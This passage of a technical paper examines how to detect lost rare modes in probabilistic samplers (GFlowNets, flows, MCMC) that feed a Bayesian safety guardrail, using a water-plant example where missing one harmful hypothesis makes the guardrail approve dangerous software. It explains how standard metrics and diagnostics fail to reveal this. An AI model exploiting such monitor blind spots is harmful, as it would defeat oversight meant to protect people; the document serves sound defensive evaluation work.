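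They also trained networks that were not allowed to stop beyond a certain distance from the start. In one case, the network placed the unseen patches along the grid's diagonal exactly where they belonged. In another, it did worse on cells with a coordinate of 14 or 15, which were far from any it had trained on. The hidden modes in these tests continued a regular pattern that the network could extrapolate, but K might not fit any pattern. If most components at the plant work as documented, a network that generalizes from them would assign a low probability to a dangerous shared component.

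Malek and colleagues favor following loss instead of novelty because networks generalize. A network may already be accurate on some hypotheses it has never visited, and a novelty bonus would waste draws on them. Their results on long parenthesis sequences fit this view, since a sampler can learn the rule for balancing parentheses without seeing every sequence. The argument helps less with K, because K's loss can't be computed until someone or something proposes K.

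Generalization can also make the sampler less likely to produce K. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses involve a component shared with the dosing system, and the data rule out all of them except K. The correct probability of the building step that introduces the shared component is 1 percent, all of it due to K. If training visits only the other 999, the sampler lowers the step's probability toward zero. Each correction is right for the hypothesis that training visited, but it also makes K less likely to be sampled, because K needs the same step.

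## Measuring coverage when the true posterior is known

If a hypothesis space is small enough to list, a developer can compute prior times likelihood for every hypothesis and divide each result by the total to get the exact posterior, p. The developer trains the sampler without using p, then compares the sampler's distribution, q, with it. The result depends heavily on the measure used for the comparison, because most of the usual ones barely change when the sampler loses K.

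### Scoring a sampler against the answer key

The table shows scores for three samplers for the water plant. The first is exact, the second gives K a probability of one in a million, and the third gives K its correct probability of 0.01 but moves 0.10 of probability from A to B. Only the second sampler would lead an averaging guardrail to approve the dangerous software.

| Measure | Exact | K nearly lost | 0.10 moved from A to B |
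|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Modes found in 1,000 draws | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modes found, weighted by mass (recall) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Average-reward "accuracy" | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Negative log-likelihood of true samples | 0.358 | 0.440 | 0.396 |
| Harm-weighted recall | 100% | 3% | 99.8% |

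Total variation distance, half the sum of |p − q| over all hypotheses, equals the missing mass M. Some GFlowNet papers instead report the average of |p − q|. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) warns that dividing by a large number of hypotheses makes any error look small. With 10,000 hypotheses, losing K would give an average of 0.000002.

Estimating q by counting draws adds noise. *gfnx* (2025), a paper on a GFlowNet software library, points out that even a perfect sampler then has a nonzero distance. With 1,000 draws at the plant, the average distance would be about 0.009 for a perfect sampler and about 0.014 for one without K. The *gfnx* experiments use the last 200,000 draws of training. On a 20 × 20 grid, this can still leave an average error of up to 0.018, which is more than the effect of losing K. Where possible, it is better to compute q from the network's step probabilities.

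Counting modes clearly reveals the loss of K if every mode has equal weight, but if modes are weighted by their mass, losing K lowers the score by only 1 percent. The result also depends on when modes are counted. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* samples every ten training steps and keeps a cumulative list of every mode found so far. A sampler that drew K once early in training and then lost it would still get credit for K.

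Precision is the share of the sampler's draws that are plausible under the posterior, and recall is the share of true posterior draws that the sampler could have produced. For images or text, where exact matches are rare, a true sample usually counts as covered if at least one generated sample lies close to it. *CADMA* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, shows that this overestimates coverage because one generated sample can cover many true ones. Among 1,000 true draws at the plant, about ten are K, and a single generated K could cover them all. CADMA matches true and generated samples one to one, so that generated K would cover only one of the ten.

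One CADMA test gradually moved samples from six of seven clusters into the remaining one. The one-to-one score differed from the correct coverage by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.204 for the ordinary neighbour-based score. An error of 0.019 is still almost twice K's mass.

Another check is to train a classifier to tell the sampler's draws from true ones, as *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes. The best possible classifier is right with probability ½ + M/2, which is 50.5 percent if K is missing. Distinguishing that from guessing takes roughly 40,000 test draws. The classifier's outputs for individual hypotheses are more useful than its overall accuracy because they estimate p/q, which is 10,000 for K.

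The negative log-likelihood averages −ln q over true posterior draws. Apart from the two mode counts, it is the only standard measure in the table that ranks the loss of K as worse than the shift from A to B. However, a test set of 100 true draws has a 37 percent chance of containing no K. When that happens, the sampler that lost K scores slightly better than the exact one, because it gives A and B a little more probability.

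Kanaujia and Arora pair this measure with its reverse, the average of −ln p over the sampler's draws. A high value of the first and a low value of the second indicate mode collapse. In their eight-mode test, the collapsed flow had an average negative log-likelihood of 373, compared with 3.3 for the flow trained with forward KL. At the plant, the sampler that has nearly lost K scores 0.440 on the first measure and 0.315 on the second, while an exact sampler scores 0.358 on both.

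None of these measures takes harm into account. Harm-weighted recall does:

Σ min(p, q) × h ÷ Σ p × h

This is the share of the exact average harm that remains when we count only the posterior mass the sampler reproduces. It falls to 3 percent when the sampler nearly loses K but hardly changes under the harmless shift. Like harm-weighted missing mass, it depends on the action.

### Grid worlds and small causal graphs

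The usual test bed for GFlowNets is a hypergrid, a grid with d dimensions and H positions along each. The sampler starts in one corner. At each step it either increases one coordinate by one or stops, and the cell where it stops is the finished object. The tester chooses every cell's reward, so the exact target probabilities are easy to calculate when the grid is small.

*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) uses a typical two-dimensional version. Every cell has a base reward of 0.001, cells on a plateau near each corner get another 0.5, and cells on a narrow peak within each plateau get 2 more. On an 8 × 8 grid, each of the four peaks is a single cell with about 25 percent of the probability, so losing one is easy to detect with almost any measure.

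Adding dimensions to the grid makes each high-reward region less probable. An eight-dimensional grid has 256 of these regions, each with at most 0.4 percent of the probability. But they are all equally probable, unlike A and K.

The grid's length, H, also matters, because the distance between peaks depends only on H, as *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) notes. If H is small and the number of dimensions moderate, a sampler that moves at random reaches the peaks fairly often, so finding them is weak evidence of good exploration. A sampler can also find all the peaks and still be inaccurate elsewhere. *GFlowState* (2026), which presents a tool for visualizing GFlowNet training, includes a case study of a sampler trained for 10,000 iterations on a 20 × 20 grid. The sampler modelled a low-reward area poorly because it rarely went there.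 This error is harmless on a grid, but K lies in the same kind of low-reward, rarely visited area.

Younis and colleagues built a harder version with tiers of reward. A cell gets the reward for a tier only if it also meets the conditions for every lower tier. With 16 positions in each of ten dimensions there are about 1.1 × 10¹² cells, too many to list, but a formula gives the number of cells in each tier and therefore the exact sum of rewards:

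Z = R₀ × Hᵈ + Σ wₜ × mₜ

Here R₀ is the reward every cell receives, wₜ is the extra reward for tier t, and mₜ is the number of cells that reach that tier. The top tier is such a small part of the grid that on-policy training almost never reaches it. A sampler that has lost a mode learns a Z that is too small, which the tester can detect by comparing it with the true Z. The tester can also compute the exact probability of any top-tier cell and compare it with the probability the network assigns.

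Causal graphs are closer to a guardrail's hypotheses because data determine their posterior. In 2022, Deleu and colleagues compared their GFlowNet with the exact posterior on small graphs. There are 543 loop-free graphs for four variables, 29,281 for five and about 3.8 million for six, so a computer can score all of them. Real or simulated data will often give one or two graphs most of the probability and others around 1 percent. A developer can list every graph whose exact posterior lies between 0.1 and 1 percent and check the network's probability for each. This tests many hypotheses like K, and the developer doesn't have to construct any of them.

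### The subgraph measure

Once a space is too large to list, total variation distance is out of reach, and many papers fall back on counting high-reward objects. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, propose a measure called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). It works as follows:

1. Choose a random set of finished objects.
2. Compute the network's probability for each object by adding up the probabilities of all the orders in which it could build that object, or estimate the sum from a sample of orders.
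3. Rescale these probabilities so that they sum to one within the set, and do the same with the rewards.
4. Compute the total variation distance between the two rescaled distributions.
5. Repeat with other sets and average the distances.

With the rescaling, there is no need to compute the sum of rewards over the whole space. If every set of the chosen size has some chance of being selected, the average is zero only when the sampler matches the target exactly. On two tasks where da Silva and colleagues could also compute total variation distance, its rank correlation with FCS was 0.99 and 0.90, and FCS took up to a thousand times less computation.

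When K is nearly lost at the plant and sets of two hypotheses are chosen uniformly, the distance is zero for A and B, 0.011 for A and K, and 0.10 for B and K. The average is 0.037, so here FCS is more sensitive to K than total variation distance is. But this depends on how often the sets include K. Da Silva and colleagues' implementation takes the sets from batches of objects drawn by a fixed policy. If that policy is the sampler itself and a batch contains 128 objects, K appears in about one batch in 7,800. The other batches contain only A and B, in the correct ratio, so their distance is zero. A tester who cares about harm should therefore put at least one harmful hypothesis in every set.

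Da Silva and colleagues also used FCS to check other popular measures. They trained two GFlowNet variants that learn from unfinished objects, but left out a constraint that ties the final step to the reward. Without this constraint, the variants can reach zero loss while drawing each object in proportion to its reward times an arbitrary learned factor. Both found more high-reward objects than ordinary trajectory balance, and both scored 100 percent on average-reward accuracy, which divides the average reward of the sampler's draws by the correct average and caps the result at 100 percent. Ordinary trajectory balance learned the right distribution but scored 94 percent on one task and 81 percent on another. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that some published results for the two variants came from runs without the constraint.

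The same conflict appears in *Signal from Structure* (2026), which uses FCS to compare training methods on graphs. A version that concentrated on potentially high-reward graphs raised the average reward of the best 100 but matched the target distribution less well.

Small problems can also expose errors that more training cannot fix. Da Silva and colleagues built cases in which a standard graph neural network cannot distinguish two building steps, even though they lead to graphs that should have 10 and 90 percent of the probability. The sampler gave each 50 percent throughout training. It learned the correct split once it could also use information about the graphs that the steps would produce.

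### Simulation-based calibration

A tester who can't compute the posterior can still create problems with a known answer by choosing the true hypothesis and simulating data from it. One such simulation proves little, since even a perfect sampler will sometimes give the truth a low probability when the data happen to be misleading. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, combine many simulations:

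1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate a data set from it.
3. Give the data to the sampler and take, say, nine draws.
4. Compute a number for the truth and for each draw, such as the harm each predicts for a given action.
5. Record how many draws have a lower number than the truth. This is the truth's rank, from 0 to 9.
6. Repeat the procedure many times and plot how often each rank occurs.

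If the sampler is exact, the truth and the draws come from the same posterior, so every rank is equally likely. A U-shaped plot of the ranks means the sampler's distributions are too narrow on average, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased in one direction.

Sampled hypotheses often tie with the true one, because the sampler may draw the truth. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) solve this by choosing randomly among the tied ranks. They also address a well-known flaw: a sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior passes the test if the number in step 4 depends only on the hypothesis. They detected such a sampler after a handful of simulations by using the likelihood of the data instead. Subtler errors are harder to find. When a sampler ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of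 the full data set showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations.

A sampler that never draws K makes a subtle error of this kind. Suppose K's prior is 0.001. In a test of 1,000 simulations, K is true about once on average, and in 37 percent of such tests it is never true. If K predicts more harm than any other hypothesis, it gets the top rank whenever it is true, which raises that rank's frequency from 10 percent to 10.09 percent. That difference would reach two standard deviations only after about 440,000 simulations. Taking 999 draws in each simulation helps, because the top rank then occurs on average twice in 1,000 simulations instead of once, but that difference is also too small to detect reliably.

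Related checks have the same weakness. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, calls checks that average over many simulated data sets "global" and those for a particular observation "local". *Coverage is not enough* (2026), a cosmology paper, cautions that stricter tests, which use regions around random reference points, are still limited by the finite number of simulations and incomplete coverage of the parameter space.

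### Testing harmful hypotheses separately

The remedy is to stratify by simulating a fixed number of data sets from harmful hypotheses instead of waiting for the prior to produce them. A tester might simulate 500 data sets from K and 500 from the rest. A test for uniform ranks would wrongly reject even an exact sampler on the 500 from K, because their ranks should not be uniform. If K has a posterior probability of 1 percent given the data, 99 exact draws contain about one K, so when K is true, the true value ranks at or near the top almost every time.

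A check that works with stratification compares averages. Schad and Modrák (2024), in *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, test software for psychology experiments using the fact that a hypothesis's posterior probability, averaged over data sets simulated from the prior, must equal its prior probability. For K this means

0.001 × (average q(K) on data from K) + 0.999 × (average q(K) on other data) = 0.001

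If an exact sampler gives K an average probability of 0.9 on data sets generated from K, it must give K an average of about 0.0001 on the rest. A sampler that always drops K gives it zero on both. With 500 data sets from K, the tester will easily see the difference. The same method works for all harmful hypotheses together, which is more practical when there are many.

Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025), in *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation*, recommend another check on whole hypotheses, which they found was usually more sensitive than ranks. Among data sets where the sampler gives K a probability of 10 percent, K should be true 10 percent of the time. If the tester has simulated K more often than its prior probability implies, they must weight each simulation in the count to correct for this.

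Both checks can still miss the plant's problem. Data simulated from K tend to favour K strongly, and a sampler may find K easily in those data but drop it when its posterior is only 1 percent. In the example above, such a sampler would have a weighted average of 0.0009 instead of 0.001. The tester therefore also needs data sets that leave K improbable but possible, most of which will come from other hypotheses. On a small problem, the tester can use the exact posterior to select data sets where K has a probability between 0.5 and 2 percent, then compare q(K) with p(K) in each. Selecting data sets by their data is valid even for rank tests, since Modrák, Moon and colleagues prove that an exact sampler's ranks stay uniform within any subset selected this way.

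*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) checks calibration around the observed data instead of across the whole prior. This could suit a guardrail, since K would be the true hypothesis in ten of 1,000 simulations at the plant instead of one. But the simulated truths must then come from the posterior. If they come from the sampler under test and it has dropped K, K will never be the true hypothesis in any simulation.

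### Planting a hypothesis

A more direct test is to insert a known hypothesis into the answer key at a chosen mass and see whether the sampler recovers it. A developer could do this with causal graphs of five variables:

1. Compute the reward of every graph for some data set, and choose a graph that shares few arrows with the most probable ones.
2. Set its reward so that it has a posterior of 10 percent. For a target mass m, the reward is m/(1 − m) times the sum of all the others, so here one ninth.
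3. Train the sampler without giving it any information about the planted graph.
4. Compute the network's probability for the planted graph, and count it as recovered if this is at least half the correct value.
5. Repeat with masses of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, and with other planted graphs and random seeds.

The test finds the smallest posterior mass at which the sampler reliably recovers a planted hypothesis. Showing reliability takes repeated trials. If the sampler recovers all of 59 randomly chosen planted hypotheses at a given mass, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it recovers at least 95 percent of such hypotheses. Reading the probability from the network also saves a lot of sampling. At a mass of 0.1 percent, it takes about 3,000 draws to be fairly sure of seeing the planted hypothesis once, and many more to distinguish the correct probability from half that value.

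A sampler that recovers planted hypotheses at 1 percent but not at 0.1 percent is not good enough for the water plant, because K would still determine the averaging guardrail's verdict at a posterior of 0.2 percent. Such a sampler would nevertheless pass most existing benchmarks.

*Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié, 2025) describes a test close to this design. Its target consists of two bell curves, with two thirds and one third of the probability. The test moves the curves apart, adds dimensions, and measures how well each sampler recovers the larger curve's share. Many samplers failed even though the smaller curve held a third of the probability. Normalizing flows trained with reverse KL can represent both curves, but they collapsed onto one unless the curves nearly touched and there were few dimensions. Annealed methods did much better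 but got worse as distance and dimension increased together.

Grenioux and colleagues vary the separation between modes and the dimension, but not how rare a mode is. A later paper, *Sampling from multi-modal distributions on Riemannian manifolds with training-free stochastic interpolants* (2026), follows their recommendation to use two modes with known weights. It draws 4,096 samples per run, of which only about four would come from a mode with 0.1 percent of the probability. None of the GFlowNet test beds described above lowers a planted mode's mass step by step, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a test.

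Grenioux and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such a simple target is unlikely to succeed on harder ones. Passing supports a weaker conclusion, particularly if the developer tuned the sampler using true samples from the target. Grenioux and colleagues tuned this way to show each method at its best, but they warn that true samples would not be available for tuning in practice. A developer should therefore fix all settings before choosing which hypotheses to plant.

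How the developer plants a graph also affects whether the sampler finds it. Raising one graph's reward by hand creates an isolated spike, with no similar graphs to lead the sampler to it. This resembles the version of K whose two statements are plausible only together. To imitate a hypothesis with plausible partial versions, the developer can choose data that support the planted graph to the right degree, so that related graphs also gain some probability. A sampler may recover a graph planted this way when it holds 0.1 percent of the posterior mass, but recover an isolated one only at 10 percent. Testing both kinds with four, five and six variables would show whether the smallest recoverable mass increases as the space grows. This matters because a real guardrail's space is far too large for the exact posterior to be computed.

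## Looking for missing mass when the true posterior is unknown

On a real problem, nobody can list all the hypotheses, so a developer cannot compare a sampler with the exact posterior or with true draws from it. Simulation-based calibration tests the sampler across many simulated data sets, but it reveals little about the posterior for the real data. For that posterior, the developer can only draw from the sampler and compute prior times likelihood for any hypothesis someone writes down.

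The usual health checks compute this product only for hypotheses the sampler has drawn, so they can give excellent results even when K is missing. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu proposes searching for modes independently of the sampler. This should take much less compute than retraining, because detecting a missing mode requires only one point inside it and an estimate of its mass.

### Effective sample size and the evidence lower bound

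Both of the common checks start from importance weights. The weight w of a draw is its prior times likelihood, divided by the probability q that the sampler gives it. Under a perfect sampler every draw has the same weight, Z, which is the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses. The effective sample size (ESS), expressed as a share of the number of draws, measures how equal the weights are:

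ESS = (average of w)² ÷ average of w²

It is 1 if all weights are equal and close to 0 if a few draws have most of the weight. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) averages the logarithms of the weights instead:

ELBO = average of ln w = ln Z − KL(q‖p)

Statisticians call Z the evidence, and the ELBO can't exceed ln Z because reverse KL is never negative.

If the water plant's sampler drops K and keeps A and B in proportion, A and B both have a weight of 0.99 × Z. The weights are equal, so the ESS is exactly 1. The ELBO is only 0.010 below its maximum, ln Z. The harmless sampler that moves 0.10 of probability from A to B has an ESS of 0.94 and an ELBO 0.048 below the maximum. The sampler without K therefore scores better on both checks. A developer wouldn't notice the 0.010 shortfall, because ln Z is unknown.

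The result is less stable if the network still gives K a probability of one in a million. With unlimited draws, the ESS would be about 0.01 because K's weight is so large. But nearly every batch of 1,000 draws misses K, and then the ESS is 1. In the rare batch that contains K once, the ESS falls to about 0.001. A developer might dismiss that batch as a fluke, even though it contains the most important draw in the test.

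Xu shows the problem on a mixture of eight bell curves in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced one of the curves exactly had an ESS of about 0.99 while missing 87 percent of the mass. Normalizing flows trained with reverse KL covered two of the eight curves and missed 78 to 87 percent of the mass, but their ESS was between 0.91 and 0.97. Xu also proves that the ESS is at least e^(−4d) if the sampler's log-probabilities are within d of the correct values in the region it covers. For errors of about 1 percent, this guarantees an ESS of at least 0.96, however much mass the sampler misses.

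A sampler that misses a mode can have a high or low ESS. In Kanaujia and Arora's experiments, the collapsed flows had the best ESS on the eight-mode target (79 percent) but the worst on the four-mode target (19 percent). The low value may have come from a few draws that landed near the missing mode and received enormous weights.

A large comparison of samplers also showed that the ELBO can favor collapse. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested a dozen sampling methods on several targets, including a model of small clothing images in ten classes. The two methods with the highest ELBOs, −18 and −58, scored 0.22 and 0.00 for mode coverage, where 1 means all classes appear equally often. Six diffusion-based methods scored about 0.6 for coverage, but their ELBOs were below −2,000. The methods that avoided collapse on this target produced poor images, but a developer choosing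 by ELBO would have picked a collapsed sampler. For seven of the benchmark's 12 targets, neither Z nor true samples were available, and Blessing and colleagues compared methods by ELBO.

Draws from the true posterior would help. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025), a paper on sampling molecular structures, describes an upper bound that averages ln w over true draws. The gap between this bound and the lower bound equals forward KL plus reverse KL. At the plant, the gap is 0.092 when K is nearly lost and 0.087 after the harmless shift, so even this measure hardly separates the two cases. One set of results in the molecular paper relies on ESS alone, with the caveat that ESS may not fully capture mode collapse. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021) reports the same difficulty in physics. Faults in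 the flows were not obvious from the flows' own draws, and finding them required validation data from a separate Markov chain method.

### Lost support and wrong proportions

ESS falls when a sampler reaches modes in the wrong proportions, because the weights then differ from mode to mode. It does not detect lost support, the mass of modes the sampler never reaches. A second kind of check compares two estimates of the normalizer Z, and it detects lost support but misses wrong proportions among the modes the sampler reaches.

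Averaging the weights over a sampler's draws is the standard way to estimate Z. If the sampler never reaches some modes, the average comes out too low:

average of w = Z × (1 − lost support)

A developer who knew Z could therefore compare the average with it to find how much posterior mass the sampler misses. If the sampler never produces K, for example, the average is 0.99 × Z. But if the sampler reaches every mode, the average is Z even when it samples the modes in the wrong proportions, so the comparison indicates that no mass is missing.

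The true Z is usually unknown, so it has to be estimated separately. Annealed sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) estimates it by moving a population of points from a distribution that is easy to sample to the target through a series of intermediate distributions, reweighting the points along the way. Xu built samplers with known faults and compared the methods on the eight bell curves and on Many-Well, a standard test with 32 modes of unequal mass. The last three columns give each method's estimate of the missing mass.

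| Target | Lost support | Wrong proportions | ESS | Using exact Z | Using SMC's Z | Xu's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves | 0.104 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.104 |
| Bell curves | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.94 | 0.104 | 0.064 | 0.165 |
| Bell curves | 0 | 0.235 | 0.50 | −0.004 | 0 | 0.236 |
| Many-Well | 0 | 0.637 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.639 |
| Many-Well | 0.008 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.012 |

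The last row most resembles the loss of K. The sampler omits the eight lightest modes of Many-Well, which together have 0.8 percent of the mass. The exact Z gives the missing mass to three decimals, more accurately than Xu's own check does. SMC's estimate of Z is too inaccurate to show the loss. Detecting the loss of K this way would require knowing Z to within less than 1 percent.

An inaccurate estimate of Z also tends to make the missing mass look too small. SMC has to cover the whole target, and with little compute its estimate of Z is often too low. If that estimate is no higher than the collapsed sampler's own, the comparison gives zero missing mass.

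Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, estimate Z once from the flow's draws and once from Markov chain draws from the target. For a flow that had lost one of two equal modes, the ratio of the two estimates was around 0.5, as expected. They advise checking that the two estimates agree. Agreement is only weak evidence that no mode is missing if the Markov chain could have missed the same mode as the flow. If both the sampler and the chain lack K but are otherwise correct, both estimates are 0.99 × Z and the ratio is 1.

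### Xu's three steps

The check avoids estimating Z and compares modes with one another instead.

1. **Search for modes.** An optimizer starts from many random points and climbs to nearby peaks of the target. It first follows the slope and then uses curvature to settle on the exact peak. On a stretched target, following the slope alone left searches for the same peak about 18 units apart, many of them at saddle points, so the curvature step is essential.
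2. **Estimate local masses.** A peak's height does not determine its mass, because a low, broad peak can contain more than a tall, narrow one. The check fits a bell curve to each peak, using the curvature to determine its width, and computes the mass under it. Dividing by the total gives each mode's estimated share of the posterior, p̂.
3. **Assign the sampler's draws.** Each draw goes to the nearest mode, with distance measured relative to the mode's shape. The share of draws at each mode is q̂.

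The estimate of the missing mass is then

M̂ = Σ max(p̂ − q̂, 0)

A bell curve may fit a peak badly, but an error that multiplies every mode's mass by the same factor cancels when the masses are converted to shares, so only errors that differ between modes matter. If these relative errors are at most η, M̂ is off by at most 2η/(1 − η). Guaranteeing an error below 0.01, which is K's posterior probability, would therefore require η to be about 0.5 percent or less. Many-Well is a favourable case because all its modes have nearly the same shape.

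The next table compares the check with the best SMC configuration Xu tried. It shows each method's computation as a share of the computation used to train the sampler, and the error averaged over five runs. "Rotated Many-Well" is a stretched and rotated version of Many-Well.

| Target | Check: error | SMC: error | Check: cost | SMC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves | 0.0183 | 0.0154 | 2.7% | 70.5% |
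| Bell curves, longer search | 0.0001 | 0.0154 | 10.4% | 70.5% |
| Many-Well | 0.0014 | 0.0080 | 2.7% | 281.7% |
| Rotated Many-Well | 0.0008 | 0.1108 | 2.7% | 281.7% |

Xu describes the check as two orders of magnitude more accurate on both harder targets. The figures support that for the rotated version, but on plain Many-Well it is only about six times more accurate.

SMC can't detect wrong proportions however much compute it uses, so Xu also tried parallel tempering, which can. It runs Markov chains on 16 versions of the target, from nearly flat to the original, and swaps positions between them so that modes found on the flatter versions reach the original. On a Many-Well sampler with a missing mass of 0.9854, the check gave 0.9855. Parallel tempering was still off by 0.012 with about five times the check's compute, and it matched the true value to four decimals with nearly 16 times.

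The check needs only draws from the sampler, not their probabilities, so Xu also applied it to a diffusion sampler for which nobody can compute q, ESS or the ELBO. One training setup produced samplers that reached only one of the 32 modes and missed 57 percent of the mass. Another, with a different limit on gradient sizes, produced samplers that reached all 32 modes but misallocated 56 percent of the mass. The check's error was below 0.006 in both cases.

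The check takes longer relative to training as dimensions are added, because computing the curvature takes more work. It took 2.7 percent of the training time in 16 dimensions and 18.7 percent in 128. Xu estimates that it would take as long as training at around 700 dimensions.

### Testing whether the search is complete

M̂ covers only the modes that the search found. Suppose the plant's sampler has dropped K and the search also misses it, finding only A and B. Both p̂ and q̂ are then about 0.909 for A and 0.091 for B, so M̂ is zero. An incomplete search can also make M̂ too high, so M̂ is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the missing mass.

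Xu therefore adds a self-diagnostic, which compares a search of R restarts with one of R/4. It clears the estimate if three conditions hold:

- The total mass found grows by less than 10 percent.
- The number of modes grows by less than 10 percent.
- Modes that only one restart reached hold less than 5 percent of the mass found.

Across three targets, four search budgets and five seeds, the diagnostic cleared 16 of 60 runs, and 15 of those had an error below 0.01. The exception came from a short search on the bell curves. With one false clearance in 16, the true rate of false clearances could be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The diagnostic also rejected many accurate estimates, but the only consequence is a longer search. Xu chose the thresholds by judgement and does not claim that they transfer to other targets.

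These tolerances are too loose for K. An error of 0.01, the standard for an accurate run, is as large as K's entire posterior probability. Suppose a search has found 100 modes and then reaches K once, in its last restart. The total mass grows by 1 percent, the number of modes grows by 1 percent, and the modes found only once hold 1 percent of the mass. The search meets all three conditions, although finding K so late suggests that more such modes remain.

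Xu's search had a more basic weakness on a standard physical test, the 13-atom Lennard-Jones cluster, where it missed most of the stable arrangements. The atoms attract and repel each other and can settle into about 1,500 such arrangements, each a local minimum of the energy. All five attempts found the lowest-energy arrangement, but each found only 413 to 446 arrangements in total, using 6,000 restarts. The mass formula also failed at first, because moving or rotating the whole cluster doesn't change its energy, so the curvature in those directions is zero. A standard correction from chemical physics fixed this.

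The incomplete search had no simple remedy, because Xu found no temperature at which the cluster had several important modes and the check was reliable. At low temperature, the lowest-energy arrangement has nearly all the probability, so there is no other important mode for a sampler to drop. At higher temperatures, several arrangements share the probability, but a search of 500 restarts captured only 3 to 4 percent of the mass the longer search found. At a temperature in between, it captured 63 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

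At higher temperatures, many of the heaviest modes were broad, shallow regions that an optimizer rarely reached, although Xu had expected them to be easy to find. The search can therefore fail to find a missing hypothesis even when it has much more posterior probability than K.

### What the check could establish about K

Even for a perfect sampler, M̂ is slightly above zero, because the formula adds chance shortfalls without subtracting chance excesses. With a thorough search, Xu measured 0.006 on the bell curves and 0.007 on Many-Well. So if K is all that's missing, an estimate of 0.01 would be hard to interpret. When the search on the bell curves was a quarter as long, a perfect sampler's M̂ was 0.098, about ten times K's mass.

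This floor may be less of an obstacle than it appears. Xu mentions 40,000 draws, and counting noise in that many draws would by itself produce values of about 0.005 and 0.007 on these two targets. If counting noise is the cause, a hundred times as many draws would reduce the floor to a tenth of its size, without further evaluations of prior times likelihood.

A developer can also check the modes one by one. If the search finds K and estimates its share at 0.01, a correct sampler should produce it about 400 times in 40,000 draws, give or take 20. A count of zero would clearly show that the sampler is missing K, even though M̂ barely changes. The developer can also use the individual shortfalls to estimate the harm-weighted missing mass, which is needed to set a guardrail's threshold.

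The harder part is finding K at all. Suppose that one restart reaches K with probability a. Then R restarts all miss it with probability

(1 − a)^R

With 1,024 restarts, the probability that all of them miss K is 37 percent if each has a 1 in 1,024 chance (a) of reaching it, and 90 percent if a is 1 in 10,000. If they all miss, K is absent from both searches that the self-diagnostic compares, so it affects neither the estimate nor the verdict. Increasing the number of restarts, R, makes this less likely, but the value of a is unknown for any mode that no restart has reached.

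### Why no search can certify a sampler

Xu proves that this limitation applies to any method that evaluates the target at finitely many points. Suppose an algorithm evaluates a target at N points and correctly concludes that the sampler is missing nothing. Now add a bump that lies far from all N points but holds 99 percent of the new total mass. The bump fades so quickly with distance that it changes the target's height, slope and curvature at each evaluated point by less than the computer's numerical precision. The algorithm therefore takes the same steps and returns the same answer, although the sampler now misses 99 percent of the mass. Such a bump always fits in a large enough space, because the small excluded regions around the N points cannot fill it.

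The proof allows the added bump to have as much mass as necessary. For discrete hypotheses with a known prior, the mass is limited because no hypothesis can give discrete data a probability above 1. In principle, a developer could use this limit to bound the missing mass. Suppose A gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 yes-or-no observations. Its likelihood is about 0.000027, so an unexamined hypothesis that predicted every observation with certainty would have a likelihood some 38,000 times higher. To rule out another 1 percent of posterior probability, the developer would have to examine hypotheses until the total prior probability of the rest was below about one three-millionth of A's. Larger data sets make this requirement much stricter, so certifying a bound this way is practical only when the developer can examine nearly the whole space.

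*The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) proves a related result for Markov chains on discrete states. It is computationally hard for any diagnostic to decide whether a chain is close to its long-run distribution at a given time or still far from it some time later, even if the diagnostic receives the chain's starting state and a correct upper limit on its convergence time. An efficient general solution would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. The result concerns the worst case, so a diagnostic may still work well on a particular chain, but no efficient diagnostic is likely to work on all chains.

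### Independent chains on discrete hypotheses

Causal graphs and programs have no slope or curvature, so Xu's check does not apply to them as it stands. The oldest alternative is to run several Markov chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. The usual statistic, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one. A value near 1 means the chains look alike.

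Chains can look alike because they are all stuck in the same mode. In *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018), five chains that started in one mode of a two-mode target passed the convergence test after 4,100 steps without finding the other mode. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) describes a similar case with four chains. A tool that also used the target density showed that the chains had missed 88 percent of the distribution.

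Evolutionary trees are a useful comparison for a guardrail because they are discrete hypotheses that biologists infer from data. Whidden and Matsen (2014), in *Quantifying MCMC exploration of phylogenetic tree space*, ran very long chains on 17 data sets and used them as a reference for runs of ordinary length. On one data set with 27 species, ordinary runs could meet the standard convergence criterion and still miss a peak with about 20 percent of the posterior. Four groupings of species then appeared to have 95 to 99 percent support instead of 75 to 80 percent. A guardrail that missed K would produce overconfident estimates in the same way, but the peak missed here had 20 times K's probability.

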